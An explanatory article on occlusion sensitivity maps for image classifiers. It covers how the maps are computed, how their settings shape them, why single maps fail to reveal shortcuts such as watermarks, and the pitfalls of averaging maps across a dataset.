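# Occlusion maps of single images, and what saliency statistics across a dataset can add

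## How an occlusion map is made and what it measures

An occlusion map is a grid of numbers showing how strongly each part of an image affects the output of an image classifier, a program that assigns pictures to categories such as "dog" or "car". To make one, a researcher covers a small patch of the image, runs the classifier again, records how much its score for a category drops, then moves the patch and repeats. A large drop means the covered part mattered. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) introduced the method, also called occlusion sensitivity.

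An occlusion map is a type of saliency map, which scores each pixel or region of an image by its influence on the model's output. Saliency maps are commonly called attribution maps or heatmaps. Researchers also combine the maps of many images into averages, tables or groupings, hoping to learn what a model does across a dataset.

### Classifiers, scores and explanations

A classifier takes in an image as an array of pixel values and produces one number for each class it has learned. For ImageNet, the photograph collection behind much of the work described here, that usually means 1,000 numbers. The raw numbers from the last layer, known as logits, can take any value. A function called softmax then turns them into probabilities that add up to one. If $S_c$ is the logit for class $c$, its probability is

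$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Either the logit or the probability can serve as the class score.

In *Believe The HiPe*, Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021) distinguish local explanations, which account for a model's output on one input, from global explanations, which describe what the model has learned from the whole dataset. They also mention the concern that a model might call a biopsy malignant because of a smudge on the slide rather than the shape of the cells. If smudges happened to go with malignant samples in the training data, the smudge would be a shortcut, a cue that goes with the label but has nothing to do with the task. An occlusion map of one biopsy can show that covering the smudge lowers the "malignant" score for that slide, but whether the model uses smudges in general is a global question.

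### The procedure

Write $x$ for the image, $s(x)$ for the model's score for the chosen class, and $\bar{x}_u$ for a copy of the image in which a fill value, such as grey, replaces the patch at position $u$. The value of the map at $u$ is then

$$A_u = s(x) - s(\bar{x}_u)$$

The value is positive if covering the patch lowered the score and negative if covering it raised the score. In the negative case, the patch's contents had counted against the class. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) uses this formula and shows a photograph of a freight car to which the network gives a probability of 0.832. With a grey patch over part of the car, the probability is 0.391, so the map's value at that position is 0.441.

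The whole algorithm is short:

1. Run the classifier on the intact image and record the score for the class of interest.
2. Place the patch in the top left corner, replace the pixels under it with the fill value, and run the classifier on this masked copy.
3. Subtract the new score from the original one and store the difference for that position.
4. Move the patch to the right by a fixed number of pixels, the stride, and repeat. At the end of a row, move down by one stride and start again from the left.

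For a 224 by 224 pixel image, a 32 by 32 patch and a stride of 16, the patch fits in (224 − 32)/16 + 1 = 13 positions along each side. That gives 13 × 13 = 169 masked copies, or 170 runs of the classifier including the intact image. Agarwal and Nguyen used a 29-pixel patch and a stride of 3, which gives a 66 by 66 map, or 4,356 masked copies of each photograph.

The published picture usually looks finer than this because the map's 169 values are stretched to cover 50,176 pixels. Agarwal and Nguyen enlarge the small grid by interpolation. Captum, an interpretability library for PyTorch, instead gives each pixel the average of the differences from all the patches that covered it (four patches, for most pixels in the example above). Both methods produce a smooth heatmap without adding any measurements.

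### What the settings control

Patch size determines the scale of the features that the map can pick up. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) showed this with two pictures of a tennis ball on an empty background, with the ball 84 pixels wide in one and 19 in the other. On the large ball, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps, because hiding so little of the ball barely changed the score. On the small ball, the highlighted region grew with the patch until it was much bigger than the ball. This is expected because a 53-pixel patch completely hides a 19-pixel ball from 35 positions along each axis, and the map marks all of them as important.

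The same authors then compared maps of 1,735 ImageNet photographs made with a 29-pixel patch to maps made with patches between 5 and 53 pixels. The maps changed a great deal, more than those of two other saliency methods did when the authors varied those methods' settings. There is no obvious fix, since nobody knows in advance how large the decisive feature in a new photograph will be. The same patch size also measures somewhat different things in a close-up of a dog and in a photograph of a dog in the distance.

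A smaller stride gives a finer map but takes longer to compute, since halving the stride roughly quadruples the number of masked copies. If the stride is larger than the width of the mask, some pixels will never be covered. According to documentation from MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB, a smaller mask shows more detail but can give noisier results.

The fill value determines what counts as removing part of an image. Grey is the traditional choice because it is close to the average colour of ImageNet photographs. Other options include the image's own mean, a blur, random pixels, or a plausible background produced by a generative model. In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) found experimentally that the colour of the box affects how important a region appears. They also point out that a plain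 box can introduce edges to which the network responds. Using more images does not remove the resulting bias.

An occlusion map can change considerably depending on whether it measures the change in a class's probability or in its logit. Suppose a picture contains a dog and a ball, and the model has only these two classes, with logits of 5 for "dog" and 3 for "ball". The probability of "dog" is 0.88. If covering a patch leaves the dog logit at 5 but raises the ball logit to 5, the probability of "dog" falls to 0.50. A probability map then marks the patch as important evidence for the dog, while a logit map shows zero. Conversely, if the logits are 12 and 2, covering a patch that lowers the dog logit by 4 reduces the probability only from 0.99995 to 0.9975. The logit map then shows a large effect at that patch, while the probability map is almost blank there.

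Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, faced a version of this problem when they generated images to maximise a class score. They used the logit because an optimiser can raise the probability of one class just by lowering the scores of the others. Most occlusion work uses the probability anyway. This is defensible if the question is what would change the model's answer, but every value then also depends on the competing classes.

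### What the number means

The simplest case is a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, $S(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. Covering a patch with the fill image $f$ then gives

$$A_u = \sum_{i \in \text{patch } u} w_i\,(x_i - f_i)$$

In a linear model, each pixel contributes its weight times the difference between its value and the fill value. A grey wall covered by a patch of the same grey therefore gets a value of zero, whatever the model's weights there. If the patches cover the whole image without overlapping, their values add up to the image's score minus the score of a completely filled-in image.

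Deep networks are not linear, so the effects of covering patches separately generally do not add up to the effect of covering them together. In a photograph of two dogs, covering either one may barely lower the "dog" score because the other is still visible. Both dogs would then look unimportant on the map, even though covering both would remove most of the evidence. The Alan Turing Institute's *Occlusion Sensitivity* page lists this among the method's limitations, noting that it cannot capture regions that contribute jointly but matter less individually. An occlusion map measures how one model's score changes when one patch is replaced with one particular fill and the rest of the image stays the same. The method's main attraction is that this is a real experiment on the model, though a narrow one.

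Other saliency methods avoid the masked copies by looking inside the network:

- Gradient maps, from Simonyan and colleagues, use the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. They take a single backward pass, but they describe the effect of a tiny change in a pixel, not of its removal.
- Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, uses gradients to weight the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and adds them up into a coarse heatmap. Its authors describe the result as very similar to an occlusion map at a cost orders of magnitude lower.
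- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, passes the score back through the layers to the pixels in such a way that the values in each layer add up to the score. This property is called completeness, and occlusion maps lack it in general.

Occlusion needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any classifier, including one whose internals the user cannot see.

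### Current use

That generality probably explains why a method from 2013 is still in use. Captum, MATLAB and MONAI, an open-source library for deep learning on medical images, all offer it. MATLAB's *occlusionSensitivity* function uses a default mask of 20% of the input size and a stride of 10%. MONAI's version accepts one image at a time and returns the probability that remains under the mask rather than the drop, so low values mark the important regions. Red and blue can therefore swap meanings between tools, and readers who compare maps need to check which quantity is shown.

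Much of the recent use is in medical imaging. Astley, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence-based classification of asthma and COPD*, trained a network to tell asthma from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) in lung scans of patients who had inhaled xenon gas. It classified 25 of 30 test patients correctly. To make the maps, they slid a cube of 32 by 32 by 32 voxels (the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels) through each scan, with 75% overlap between neighbouring positions. They had resized the scans for this network to 128 by 128 by 32 voxels, so the cube was as deep as the scan and the maps are unlikely to show much detail in that direction. In one patient, the important areas lay in the background, outside the lungs, and the researchers took this as a reason to have little confidence in that prediction. This use of the map seems sensible, because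 the map explains a single prediction and they used it to judge only that prediction.

Patch size, stride and fill value vary widely between studies. *Explainable ensemble transfer learning for skin lesion classification with multi-method explainability validation* (2026) used a grey patch of 28 pixels and a stride of 14. *Multi-modal deep learning and explainable AI for predicting multiple dementia-related neuropathologies* (2026) moved a cube of 3 voxels per side through brain scans without overlap and set the voxels inside it to zero. The dementia researchers then averaged their maps over 100 test subjects to find patterns that hold across individuals, moving from a local explanation towards a global one.

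### The original experiment

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether an image classifier finds the object in a picture or just uses the surroundings. They trained an eight-layer convolutional network on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. They then slid a grey square over three test images and recorded, for each position, the class the network ranked first and the probability it gave the correct class. For each image, they also tracked one feature map (the grid of responses from a single learned filter) in the fifth layer, choosing the map that responded most strongly when nothing was covered.

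For most positions of the square, the network classifies a picture of a Pomeranian and a ball as "pomeranian". When the square covers the dog's face but not the ball, the classification changes to "tennis ball". In the picture of a car, the strongest feature in the fifth layer responds to the text on the car, but the probability of the correct class is most sensitive to the wheel. Someone who looked only at the most active feature would have guessed wrong about what drives the output. Similarly, in a picture with several objects, the strongest feature responds to faces, while the classifier is sensitive to the dog. Zeiler and Fergus explain the mismatch by the classifier's use of many feature maps at once.

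The authors concluded from these pictures that "the examples clearly show the model is localizing the objects within the scene". They added in their closing discussion that the model is "highly sensitive to local structure in the image" and "not just using broad scene context".

The Pomeranian image is enough to show that the network does not always go by context. But the claim is about the model, without restriction, and most readers will take it to mean that the network generally relies on the object. To judge that broader claim, one would need to know how often the pattern holds across ImageNet's 1,000 classes and how the authors chose their three images, which they do not explain. Their one attempt to compare occlusions of the same part across several images, a test on the faces of five dogs, measured changes in the network's internal features, not in its class scores.

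## Why one map does not tell you about the next image

In a deep network, a part that matters in one image may not matter in the same way in another, so three pictures are not enough to support a claim about the whole model. This is partly because of the networks themselves, partly because of what a map records, and partly because of how people pick the images. The problem is much smaller for linear models, where a part matters in nearly the same way in every image.

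### Linear and non-linear models

In the linear model described earlier, covering a single feature lowers the score by $w_i\,(x_i - f_i)$. Maps of two images will look different because the values $x_i$ differ, but the same weights lie behind both. One map is even enough to work the weights out, by dividing each drop by $x_i - f_i$ wherever the feature differs from the fill. Suppose the fill is 0, a feature has the value 3, and covering it lowers the score by 6. Its weight must be 2. If the feature has the value 1 in the next image, covering it there will lower the score by 2, and nobody needs to run the model to find out. (This requires covering features one at a time, since a larger patch gives only the sum of many such terms.)

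Many image networks consist of units that pass on a positive input and output zero for a negative one. For small changes to one image, the logits of such a network behave like those of a linear model whose weights depend on which units are active. Another image activates other units, so other weights apply. Covering a patch can also switch units on or off, which changes the weights.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compare a linear and a non-linear classifier on a classic set of flower measurements. Both separate one species of iris from two others by the length and width of the sepals, the leaf-like parts around the petals. The linear classifier uses sepal width for every flower, while the non-linear one uses a different combination of width and length for each. Explaining the non-linear classifier's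 decision for one flower therefore does not show which measurement decided the next.

In a figure by the same authors, saliency maps from a deep network that recognises ships mark the wheelhouse as the strongest evidence for some ships, and the sails or the bow for others. Someone who saw only the map of a sailing ship could correctly say that the sails mattered in that image, but would be wrong to expect the same for a ship without sails. The figure does not measure how often each part dominates, but it shows that one class can have several kinds of map.

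The importance of a region can also depend on what else is in the picture. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a photograph of a seashore that a network classified as "shopping cart" because a fence looked like one. The probability of "shopping cart" was 52% with only the fence visible and more than 83% with both the fence and its reflection visible. The reflection alone was not enough for the label. It added about 30 percentage points when the fence was visible, but we can infer little from that about how much a similar reflection would add in a picture with no fence.

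*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) gives a more extreme example. It shows a set of pixels that is enough for the class "ladybug" when everything else is masked, but adding just 10 more pixels changes the classification. Networks may well behave more erratically on mostly blank images than on whole photographs, because such images are far from anything in a normal training set. Still, the example shows that a pixel's effect can depend on which other pixels are visible.

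### Redundant evidence

Even a very simple rule can produce opposite maps. Suppose an image has two regions, with evidence for the class of strength $a$ in one and $b$ in the other, and the model's score is $\max(a, b)$, the larger of the two. Covering a region sets its evidence to zero. The drops are then

$$A_a = \max(a,b) - \max(0,b), \qquad A_b = \max(a,b) - \max(a,0)$$

| Image | $a$ | $b$ | Score | Drop when $a$ is covered | Drop when $b$ is covered | Drop when both are covered |
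|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both regions strong | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Only $a$ present | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only $b$ present | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $b$ slightly weaker | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

The model applies the same rule and gives a score of 1 every time, but a reader who saw only one of the maps would draw a false conclusion about the model. When both regions are strong, the map suggests that neither matters. When only $a$ is present, it suggests that the model relies on $a$ and ignores $b$, and when only $b$ is present, it suggests the reverse.

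A model that uses neither region would also produce this blank map. Covering both regions at once would distinguish the two models, but an ordinary occlusion map covers only one position at a time. The 13 by 13 grid from the earlier example has 14,196 pairs of positions, so testing every pair would take more than 80 times as many runs of the classifier.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose the score is the smaller of $a$ and $b$, so a high score requires both regions. If $a = b = 1$, the score is 1, and covering either region reduces it to 0. The two drops add up to 2, twice the original score.

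Photographs with several animals, such as the two dogs mentioned earlier, are a natural case of the $\max(a, b)$ rule. *EXP-CAM* (2025) searches for a small part of an image that preserves the classifier's label, and in a picture of several otters it finds a separate explanation for each otter. Redundancy can also occur within a single object. For example, a dog's face and its body may each be enough to preserve the label.

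To find out how common this is, Shitole and colleagues divided each of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set into a 7 by 7 grid. They looked for small combinations of patches that, shown alone, kept at least 90% of the network's original probability for the class. Their search started from promising patches, added one patch at a time and kept only the best combinations at each step. For 80% of the photographs, 10 or fewer of the 49 patches (10 is about a fifth of the picture) were enough.

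The paper's figures for how many separate combinations an image has contradict each other. With no overlap allowed, the widest search found an average of 1.87 combinations per image, and two was the most common number. But for the same search, the paper also reports that 79% of images have exactly one, and its percentages imply an average of only about 1.2.

Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, ran Shitole and colleagues' method on 3,923 ImageNet photographs with a different network, ResNet50. They found two or more combinations in about 30% of the images, which is closer to the lower of the two earlier figures. Their own method, MULTEX, exposes circular areas of the image instead of using a grid. It enlarges or moves each area until the exposed pixels alone produce the original top class, then removes the pixels that are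 not needed.

In 48% of the same photographs, MULTEX found at least two non-overlapping regions that each kept 90% of the original confidence. When the regions only had to produce the right class, at any confidence, the share rose to 92%. A vision transformer, which has a different architecture, had fewer such regions per image. The share depends on the network and on what counts as sufficient, but redundancy is common by any of these measures. Neither search is exhaustive, so there are probably regions that neither found.

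An image with two sufficient regions can still have an occlusion map that isn't blank. Covering part of one region leaves the other intact, but this guarantees that the predicted class stays the same only if adding pixels to a sufficient region never undoes the classification. Shitole and colleagues make a similar assumption and call it reasonable, though the ladybug example shows that it can fail. It is safer to expect that redundancy often makes a map fainter, and that nobody can tell from the map alone whether this has happened.

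Redundancy also lets two models reach the same answer from different evidence. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) compares the smallest sufficient sets of pixels across 15 classifiers. For one image of a seashell, ResNet152 needs very few pixels, and they lie in a completely different region from those the other models need. A map therefore describes one model on one image, and changing either can change the map.

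Shitole and colleagues also tested whether a single map lets people predict a model's behaviour. They showed 60 engineering students ten photographs, each with two partly covered versions, and asked which version the model would score higher. Students who saw a Grad-CAM heatmap answered 5.3 questions correctly on average, and those who saw a heatmap from I-GOS, another saliency method, answered 5.4, compared with 5 expected from guessing. Students who saw a diagram of several sufficient regions, with the effect of removing patches from each, averaged 8.6.

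The result is striking because the question concerned the same image, not a new one, but the test favoured the diagrams. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers*, a 2021 overview by the same group, explains that the study focused on images with multiple explanations, which are the images where a single heatmap should do badly. The diagrams also let students click on an answer to highlight the relevant regions. Without that feature, scores were lower but still significantly better than with heatmaps. Neither heatmap method was occlusion, so the study is only indirect evidence about occlusion maps.

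### Coordinates without names

An occlusion map stores values by position. In the 13 by 13 grid, the cell in the second row and third column corresponds to a patch that starts 16 pixels from the top and 32 from the left. In one photograph the patch may hide a dog's ear, and in the next a piece of sky. So a high value in that cell is no reason to expect a high value in the same cell of the next map, unless all the images share a layout, as brain scans do after researchers align them to a common template.

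A single map marks an area of the image, and the reader decides what to call it. If the reader sees a face there, the finding becomes "the model relies on the face". People rarely notice that they have supplied the name themselves. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, also point out that saliency maps indicate which pixels are influential but not what those pixels represent. Naming the area is a judgement, and several names usually fit. For example, a patch over a dog's face may also cover its collar.

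Even if you correctly name the part of an image that a map highlights, you may not know which property of that part the model uses. *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024), by the same two authors, notes that maps show positions but leave out colour, texture and meaning. If covering a car's wheel lowers the score, the model may be responding to the round shape, the dark colour or the spokes. All three explanations fit this car's map, but they predict different results for a car with white wheels.

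In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) give an example where the effect reverses even though the position and the name stay the same. They trained a classifier to tell smiling from unsmiling faces and added a watermark to the bottom right of every photograph, usually bold on smiling faces and more transparent on the others. This is a planted shortcut, a cue that researchers add to the training data so that they know what an explanation method should find.

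The researchers made saliency maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. In photographs of smiling people, a bold watermark counted strongly in favour of "smiling", sometimes so strongly that the shape of the mouth hardly mattered. In a photograph of an unsmiling person with a bold watermark, the mark counted against the correct class. One of these maps alone could show that the corner with the watermark mattered, but identifying boldness as the cue requires comparing several images or knowing about the watermark beforehand.

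Explanations in words should carry over well from image to image if the only trouble with maps were that they lack names. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. They erased concepts such as "harbour" or "forest" from a network's internal representation of an image, rather than covering pixels, and looked for minimal sets of concepts that were enough to keep the prediction, or whose removal changed it. They then grouped images with the same true class and the same prediction, such as correctly classified cars, and counted how many images in the group each explanation fitted.

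A few explanations applied to a large part of the group, while many others applied to only a few images each. So an explanation taken from one image may describe a common pattern or a rare exception, and you can't tell which from that image alone. But in most of the groups, ten or fewer explanations covered every image, which suggests that the images share patterns.

That second result is weaker than it sounds, because each image has so many explanations that ten of them can more easily cover every image. For correctly classified cars, one version of the method found about 1,600 sets per image whose removal changed the prediction. Some of the widely shared explanations are also odd. A top explanation for ships in one model combines "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage". The uneven counts are probably the more solid finding, and they indicate that putting names to an explanation does not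 by itself make it apply across images.

### Shortcuts that are missing from the sample

An occlusion map can only measure the effect of what is in the image. If a model relies on a watermark whenever there is one, its map of an unmarked photograph will not show that reliance.

Suppose a shortcut occurs in a share $p$ of the images and someone makes maps of $n$ images chosen at random. The chance that one image lacks the shortcut is $1 - p$, so the chance that all of them lack it is

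$$(1-p)^n$$

For a 95% chance of including at least one image with the shortcut, this has to be 0.05 or less, which gives

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For $p = 0.01$ the right-hand side is 298.1, so it takes 299 maps.

| Share of images with the shortcut | Chance that 3 maps all miss it | Chance that 10 maps all miss it | Chance that 100 maps all miss it | Maps for a 95% chance of at least one hit |
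|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51.2% | 10.7% | under 0.1% | 14 |
| 5% | 85.7% | 59.9% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 97.0% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 299 |

If a shortcut is present in a fifth of the data, about half of all random samples of three images would contain no example of it, and three is the number in Zeiler and Fergus's original occlusion experiment. Even with ten maps, which is more than many papers print, a shortcut present in 1% of the data would be absent nine times out of ten.

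The share also depends on which images you sample from. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the PASCAL VOC collection carry a watermark, so 14 random maps of horses would probably include one. But if horses made up one image in twenty, and only horse photographs had the watermark, it would appear in 1% of the whole collection. Someone sampling from all classes would then need 299 maps to have the same chance of including one.

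These numbers are optimistic, because they hold only if every map of an affected image shows the shortcut. Hinns and Martens (2025) warn that explanations may not reveal a shortcut in every instance, even when the model exploits it consistently. In the $\max(a, b)$ model, for example, covering the watermark changes nothing if the horse and the watermark are each enough for the class. If the shortcut showed in the maps of only half the affected images, the effective share would fall from 1% to 0.5%, and the required number of maps would rise from 299 to 598.

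Someone also has to recognise the pattern. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected heatmaps for all 20 PASCAL VOC classes by hand and did not notice that their network was using the padding at the edges of aeroplane pictures. They had added this padding only to make the images square. Marks along a border are easy to dismiss as noise when nobody expects a cue there.

Delzer and Bender write that examining heatmaps for individual predictions "does not allow us to conclude that a model consistently ...". Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums, and researchers use the name for models that get the right answer through a shortcut. Delzer and Bender point out that explanations for some samples can look valid simply because those inputs do not contain the misleading feature. A few reassuring maps are therefore weak evidence that a model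 is sound.

### Choosing which images to show

The calculation assumes that the images are a random sample, and the examples in a paper or product demonstration often are not. Authors have good reason to choose clear examples, since a clean heatmap over a dog's face explains the method better than a scattered one. But examples chosen for clarity may not show how the model usually behaves.

Suppose only 30% of a model's maps are centred on the object. If someone draws three images at random, the chance that all three maps are centred is $0.3^3$, or 2.7%. That result would be fairly surprising, and some evidence that the true share is higher. But if they make 20 maps and print the best three, the chance that at least three of the 20 are centred is 96%, so they could almost certainly print a figure that looks the same even with a true share of 30%.

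Someone who wants to show that a model is unreliable can also search for a strange map, and a large dataset will nearly always contain one. Readers can judge either kind of figure only if they know how many maps the authors made and how they chose among them.

Stating the rule for choosing images helps, although the rule may narrow the claim. When Hinns and Martens examined 100 photographs each of chihuahuas, fire engines and zebras for their 2025 paper, they discarded mislabelled and ambiguous pictures and those where another subject overshadowed the animal or vehicle. This is sensible for finding out which parts of a chihuahua matter, but the results describe clear photographs. A model may rely more on the background when the dog is small or half hidden.

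### What a single map can establish

A single map is still useful, because one example is enough to show that a model sometimes does something. The number of images matters when the claim is about what a model usually does, and matters most when the claim is that the model never does something.

In an example from Chockler and colleagues, ResNet50 classified a photograph of a tennis player as "racket", which looks reasonable. MULTEX found three separate small regions that each produced the same class with the rest of the image masked. Two of them contained part of the racket and had a confidence of about 0.23. The third was part of the player's shorts, with a confidence of 0.25. This one image refutes the claim that the network needs part of a racket to be visible to give that answer. A developer could then test how often tennis clothing alone produces the label.

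A single map can also be the right tool for explaining a single decision. A doctor deciding whether to trust a model's output for one patient needs to know what affected that output, and the average patient's map may not help. The asthma and COPD study used an occlusion map this way. A single map can also help in investigating one mistake, as when the fence and its reflection explain why the model labeled the seashore a shopping cart, whether or not any other seashore image has the same problem.

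Even for one decision, high values in the map deserve more trust than low ones. If covering a patch lowers the score substantially, the output depended on what was in that patch, at least compared with the fill that replaced it, so the test is worth repeating with another fill. If covering the patch changes nothing, the patch may be irrelevant, or its contents may be duplicated elsewhere in the image.

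A follow-up experiment can make a single case much more convincing. Lapuschkin and colleagues took a photograph of a Ferrari that their classifier had correctly labelled as a car and pasted in the watermark from the horse pictures. The label changed to "horse". This is strong evidence that the mark can override the object in the picture, but repeating the test on more Ferraris would not show how many of the classifier's horse predictions depend on the mark.

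## Averaging maps by position

The simplest way to combine many occlusion maps is to average them cell by cell. This produces a mean map, a heatmap whose cells show the average effect of covering each position. A mean map includes every image, so it avoids hand-picked examples. But it is informative only if the same coordinates contain similar things across images, and if a drop of 0.3 means roughly the same in every image.

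Write $A_u^{(i)}$ for the value at position $u$ in the map of image $i$. The mean map of $n$ images is then

$$\bar{A}_u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_u^{(i)}$$

The same stack of maps yields several other statistics:

- The mean of absolute values, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |A_u^{(i)}|$, measures how much covering the position changes the score in either direction.
- The variance, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (A_u^{(i)} - \bar{A}_u)^2$, measures how much the effect differs between images.
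- The share above a threshold is the percentage of images in which covering the position lowers the score by more than a chosen amount, such as 0.1.

### Putting maps on a common scale

Suppose covering a patch lowers the probability of "horse" from 0.99 to 0.49 in one photograph and from 0.55 to 0.25 in another. Which patch mattered more depends on how you measure the drop:

| Measure | From 0.99 to 0.49 | From 0.55 to 0.25 |
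|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Drop divided by the original score | 0.505 | 0.545 |
| Drop in log-odds, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$ | 4.64 | 1.30 |

A drop in score from 99% to 49% is larger in absolute terms than a drop from 55% to 25%, but smaller relative to the original score. In log-odds, the first drop is more than three times as large because it requires much more contrary evidence. A mean map averages these values across images, so the choice of measure determines which images count most.

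Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019) warn in *Global Saliency* that saliency maps are built for comparing pixels within one image, so their values cannot necessarily be combined across images. They see completeness, which requires the values of each map to add up to the model's score, as a partial solution. A value of 0.1 then always stands for 0.1 of the score. The values of an occlusion map need not add up to the score. In the two-region models described earlier, an image with a score of 1 could have drops that added up to 0, 1 or 2, depending on whether the evidence was redundant.

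Even with completeness, a map that adds up to 0.99 has more influence on the mean than one that adds up to 0.55. Pfau and colleagues also compared two skin-lesion classifiers trained on different selections of images. A statistical test found a difference between the two models' saliency values but not between their confidence values. They concluded that researchers need to normalise saliency for each model separately, even when the models are about equally confident.

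There are three common ways to rescale the maps:

Dividing each drop by the model's original score for the class turns it into a share of that score. This works badly when the original score is low, because a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 becomes 0.5, about the same as a fall from 0.99 to 0.49. Leaving out images with very low scores avoids this, but the mean map then describes only the remaining images.

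A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a value differs from the mean. Calculating it within each image gives every map the same spread, even maps that are almost blank. A single peak in an otherwise empty grid of 169 positions has a z-score of about 13, whether the drop there was 0.3 or 0.003. Pfau and colleagues instead used one mean and one standard deviation for all pixels of all images in a dataset. This makes models easier to compare and preserves the differences between images, but images the model classifies confidently still have more influence.

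**Ranks.** Ranking the positions within each image removes the scale, since multiplying all the values by ten leaves their order unchanged. It also discards how far the highest value is above the second highest. Pfau and colleagues tried a rank-based measure, the share of an image's most salient pixels that fall on a given feature. For Grad-CAM, the results looked similar to those from averaging the raw values, but for a second saliency method they did not.

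The best scaling depends on the purpose. Raw drops are reasonable for measuring how much of the score a region accounts for, provided the model is about equally confident on all the images. Within-image ranks are suited to finding which region usually ranks first. A pattern that appears under only one scaling may be a product of that scaling.

### When positive and negative values cancel

If covering the bottom right corner lowers the score by 0.4 in half of the images and raises it by 0.4 in the other half, the mean change there is zero. A reader would conclude that the model ignores the corner, although it affects every prediction.

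This could happen with Delzer and Bender's smile classifier, where a bold watermark counted for the correct class on smiling faces and against it on unsmiling ones. Averaging maps of the correct class over both kinds of photograph would therefore cancel part of the shortcut's effect at the watermark's position.

The mean of absolute values keeps opposing effects from cancelling, but random errors no longer cancel either. Suppose the values at an unimportant position are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 100 images, the ordinary mean will typically be within about 0.01 of zero. The mean of absolute values will be about 0.08, and adding more images will not reduce it. An unstable region can therefore look more important than a region with a small but consistent effect. Both maps are worth looking at, since a position with a mean near zero and a high mean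 absolute value has either opposing effects or a lot of noise.

### One hundred horses

Averaging by position can hide a model's strongest cue, even if every value is positive and on the same scale. Suppose 20 of 100 horse photographs carry a source tag, a line of text like the watermark in the PASCAL VOC collection, with five tags in each corner. The share is realistic, but the positions are invented. Covering a tag lowers the "horse" score by 0.8. Covering the horse's head, which is always in the centre, lowers the score by 0.3. Covering anything else has no effect.

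At each corner, the value is 0.8 in five images and zero in the other 95, so the mean is 5 × 0.8/100 = 0.04. The mean at the centre is 0.3.

| Statistic | Each corner | Centre | One corner, if it held all 20 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Standard deviation | 0.17 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Share of images with a drop above 0.1 | 5% | 100% | 20% |
| Share of images with a drop above 0.5 | 5% | 0% | 20% |

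In any photograph that has a tag, the tag matters more than twice as much as the head, but in the mean map the head appears to matter 7.5 times as much as any corner. If the colour scale runs from 0 to the maximum of 0.3, the corners would appear at only 13% of full intensity, which is easy to overlook or dismiss as noise.

The tag appears in only a fifth of the images, which reduces its mean from 0.8 to 0.16, and its spread over four corners reduces that to 0.04. The first reduction is arguably correct if the question is how much each position contributes over the whole dataset, since most of these photographs have no tag. The second depends only on where the tags happen to be, since the model responds to a tag in the same way in every corner. Averaging over the named part "source tag" instead of over coordinates would combine the four groups.

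Rescaling the maps does not help. If each map is a 13 by 13 grid in which the head and the tag occupy one cell each, within-image z-scores average 11.3 at the centre and 0.5 at each corner. The head's lead grows from 7.5 times to about 21 times, because standardising every map removes the information that the drops at the tags were unusually large.

The standard deviation is more useful. It is 0.17 at each corner and zero at the centre, so a map of it would highlight the corners. Real photographs would give a less clear pattern, because heads vary in size and position, as does the effect of covering them. A high standard deviation also doesn't show what differs between the images, so someone would still have to open the photographs with the largest corner values. The share of drops above 0.5 also highlights the corners, but only because 0.5 lies between the two effects. With a threshold of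 0.1, the head dominates again.

Ships are a real example of the same problem. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that individual maps marked the wheelhouse, the sails or the bow, but when they averaged heatmaps of ships, the most salient region was the centre of the image. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so the mean map probably reflects their habits at least as much as it reflects the model. A model that relied on sails and one that relied on hulls could have similar mean maps.

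Lapuschkin and colleagues contrast ships with aeroplanes in this respect. They do not explain the difference, but it may be partly because their network also used the padding at the edges of aeroplane pictures. Padding is always at the border, so averaging by position would preserve its effect. A mean map is much better at finding shortcuts that stay in the same part of the picture than shortcuts whose position varies.

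### Images that share a layout

Averaging by position makes the most sense when the same coordinates show the same thing in every image. In brain imaging, software can warp each scan to fit a common template, a step called registration, so that a given coordinate falls on roughly the same structure in every brain.

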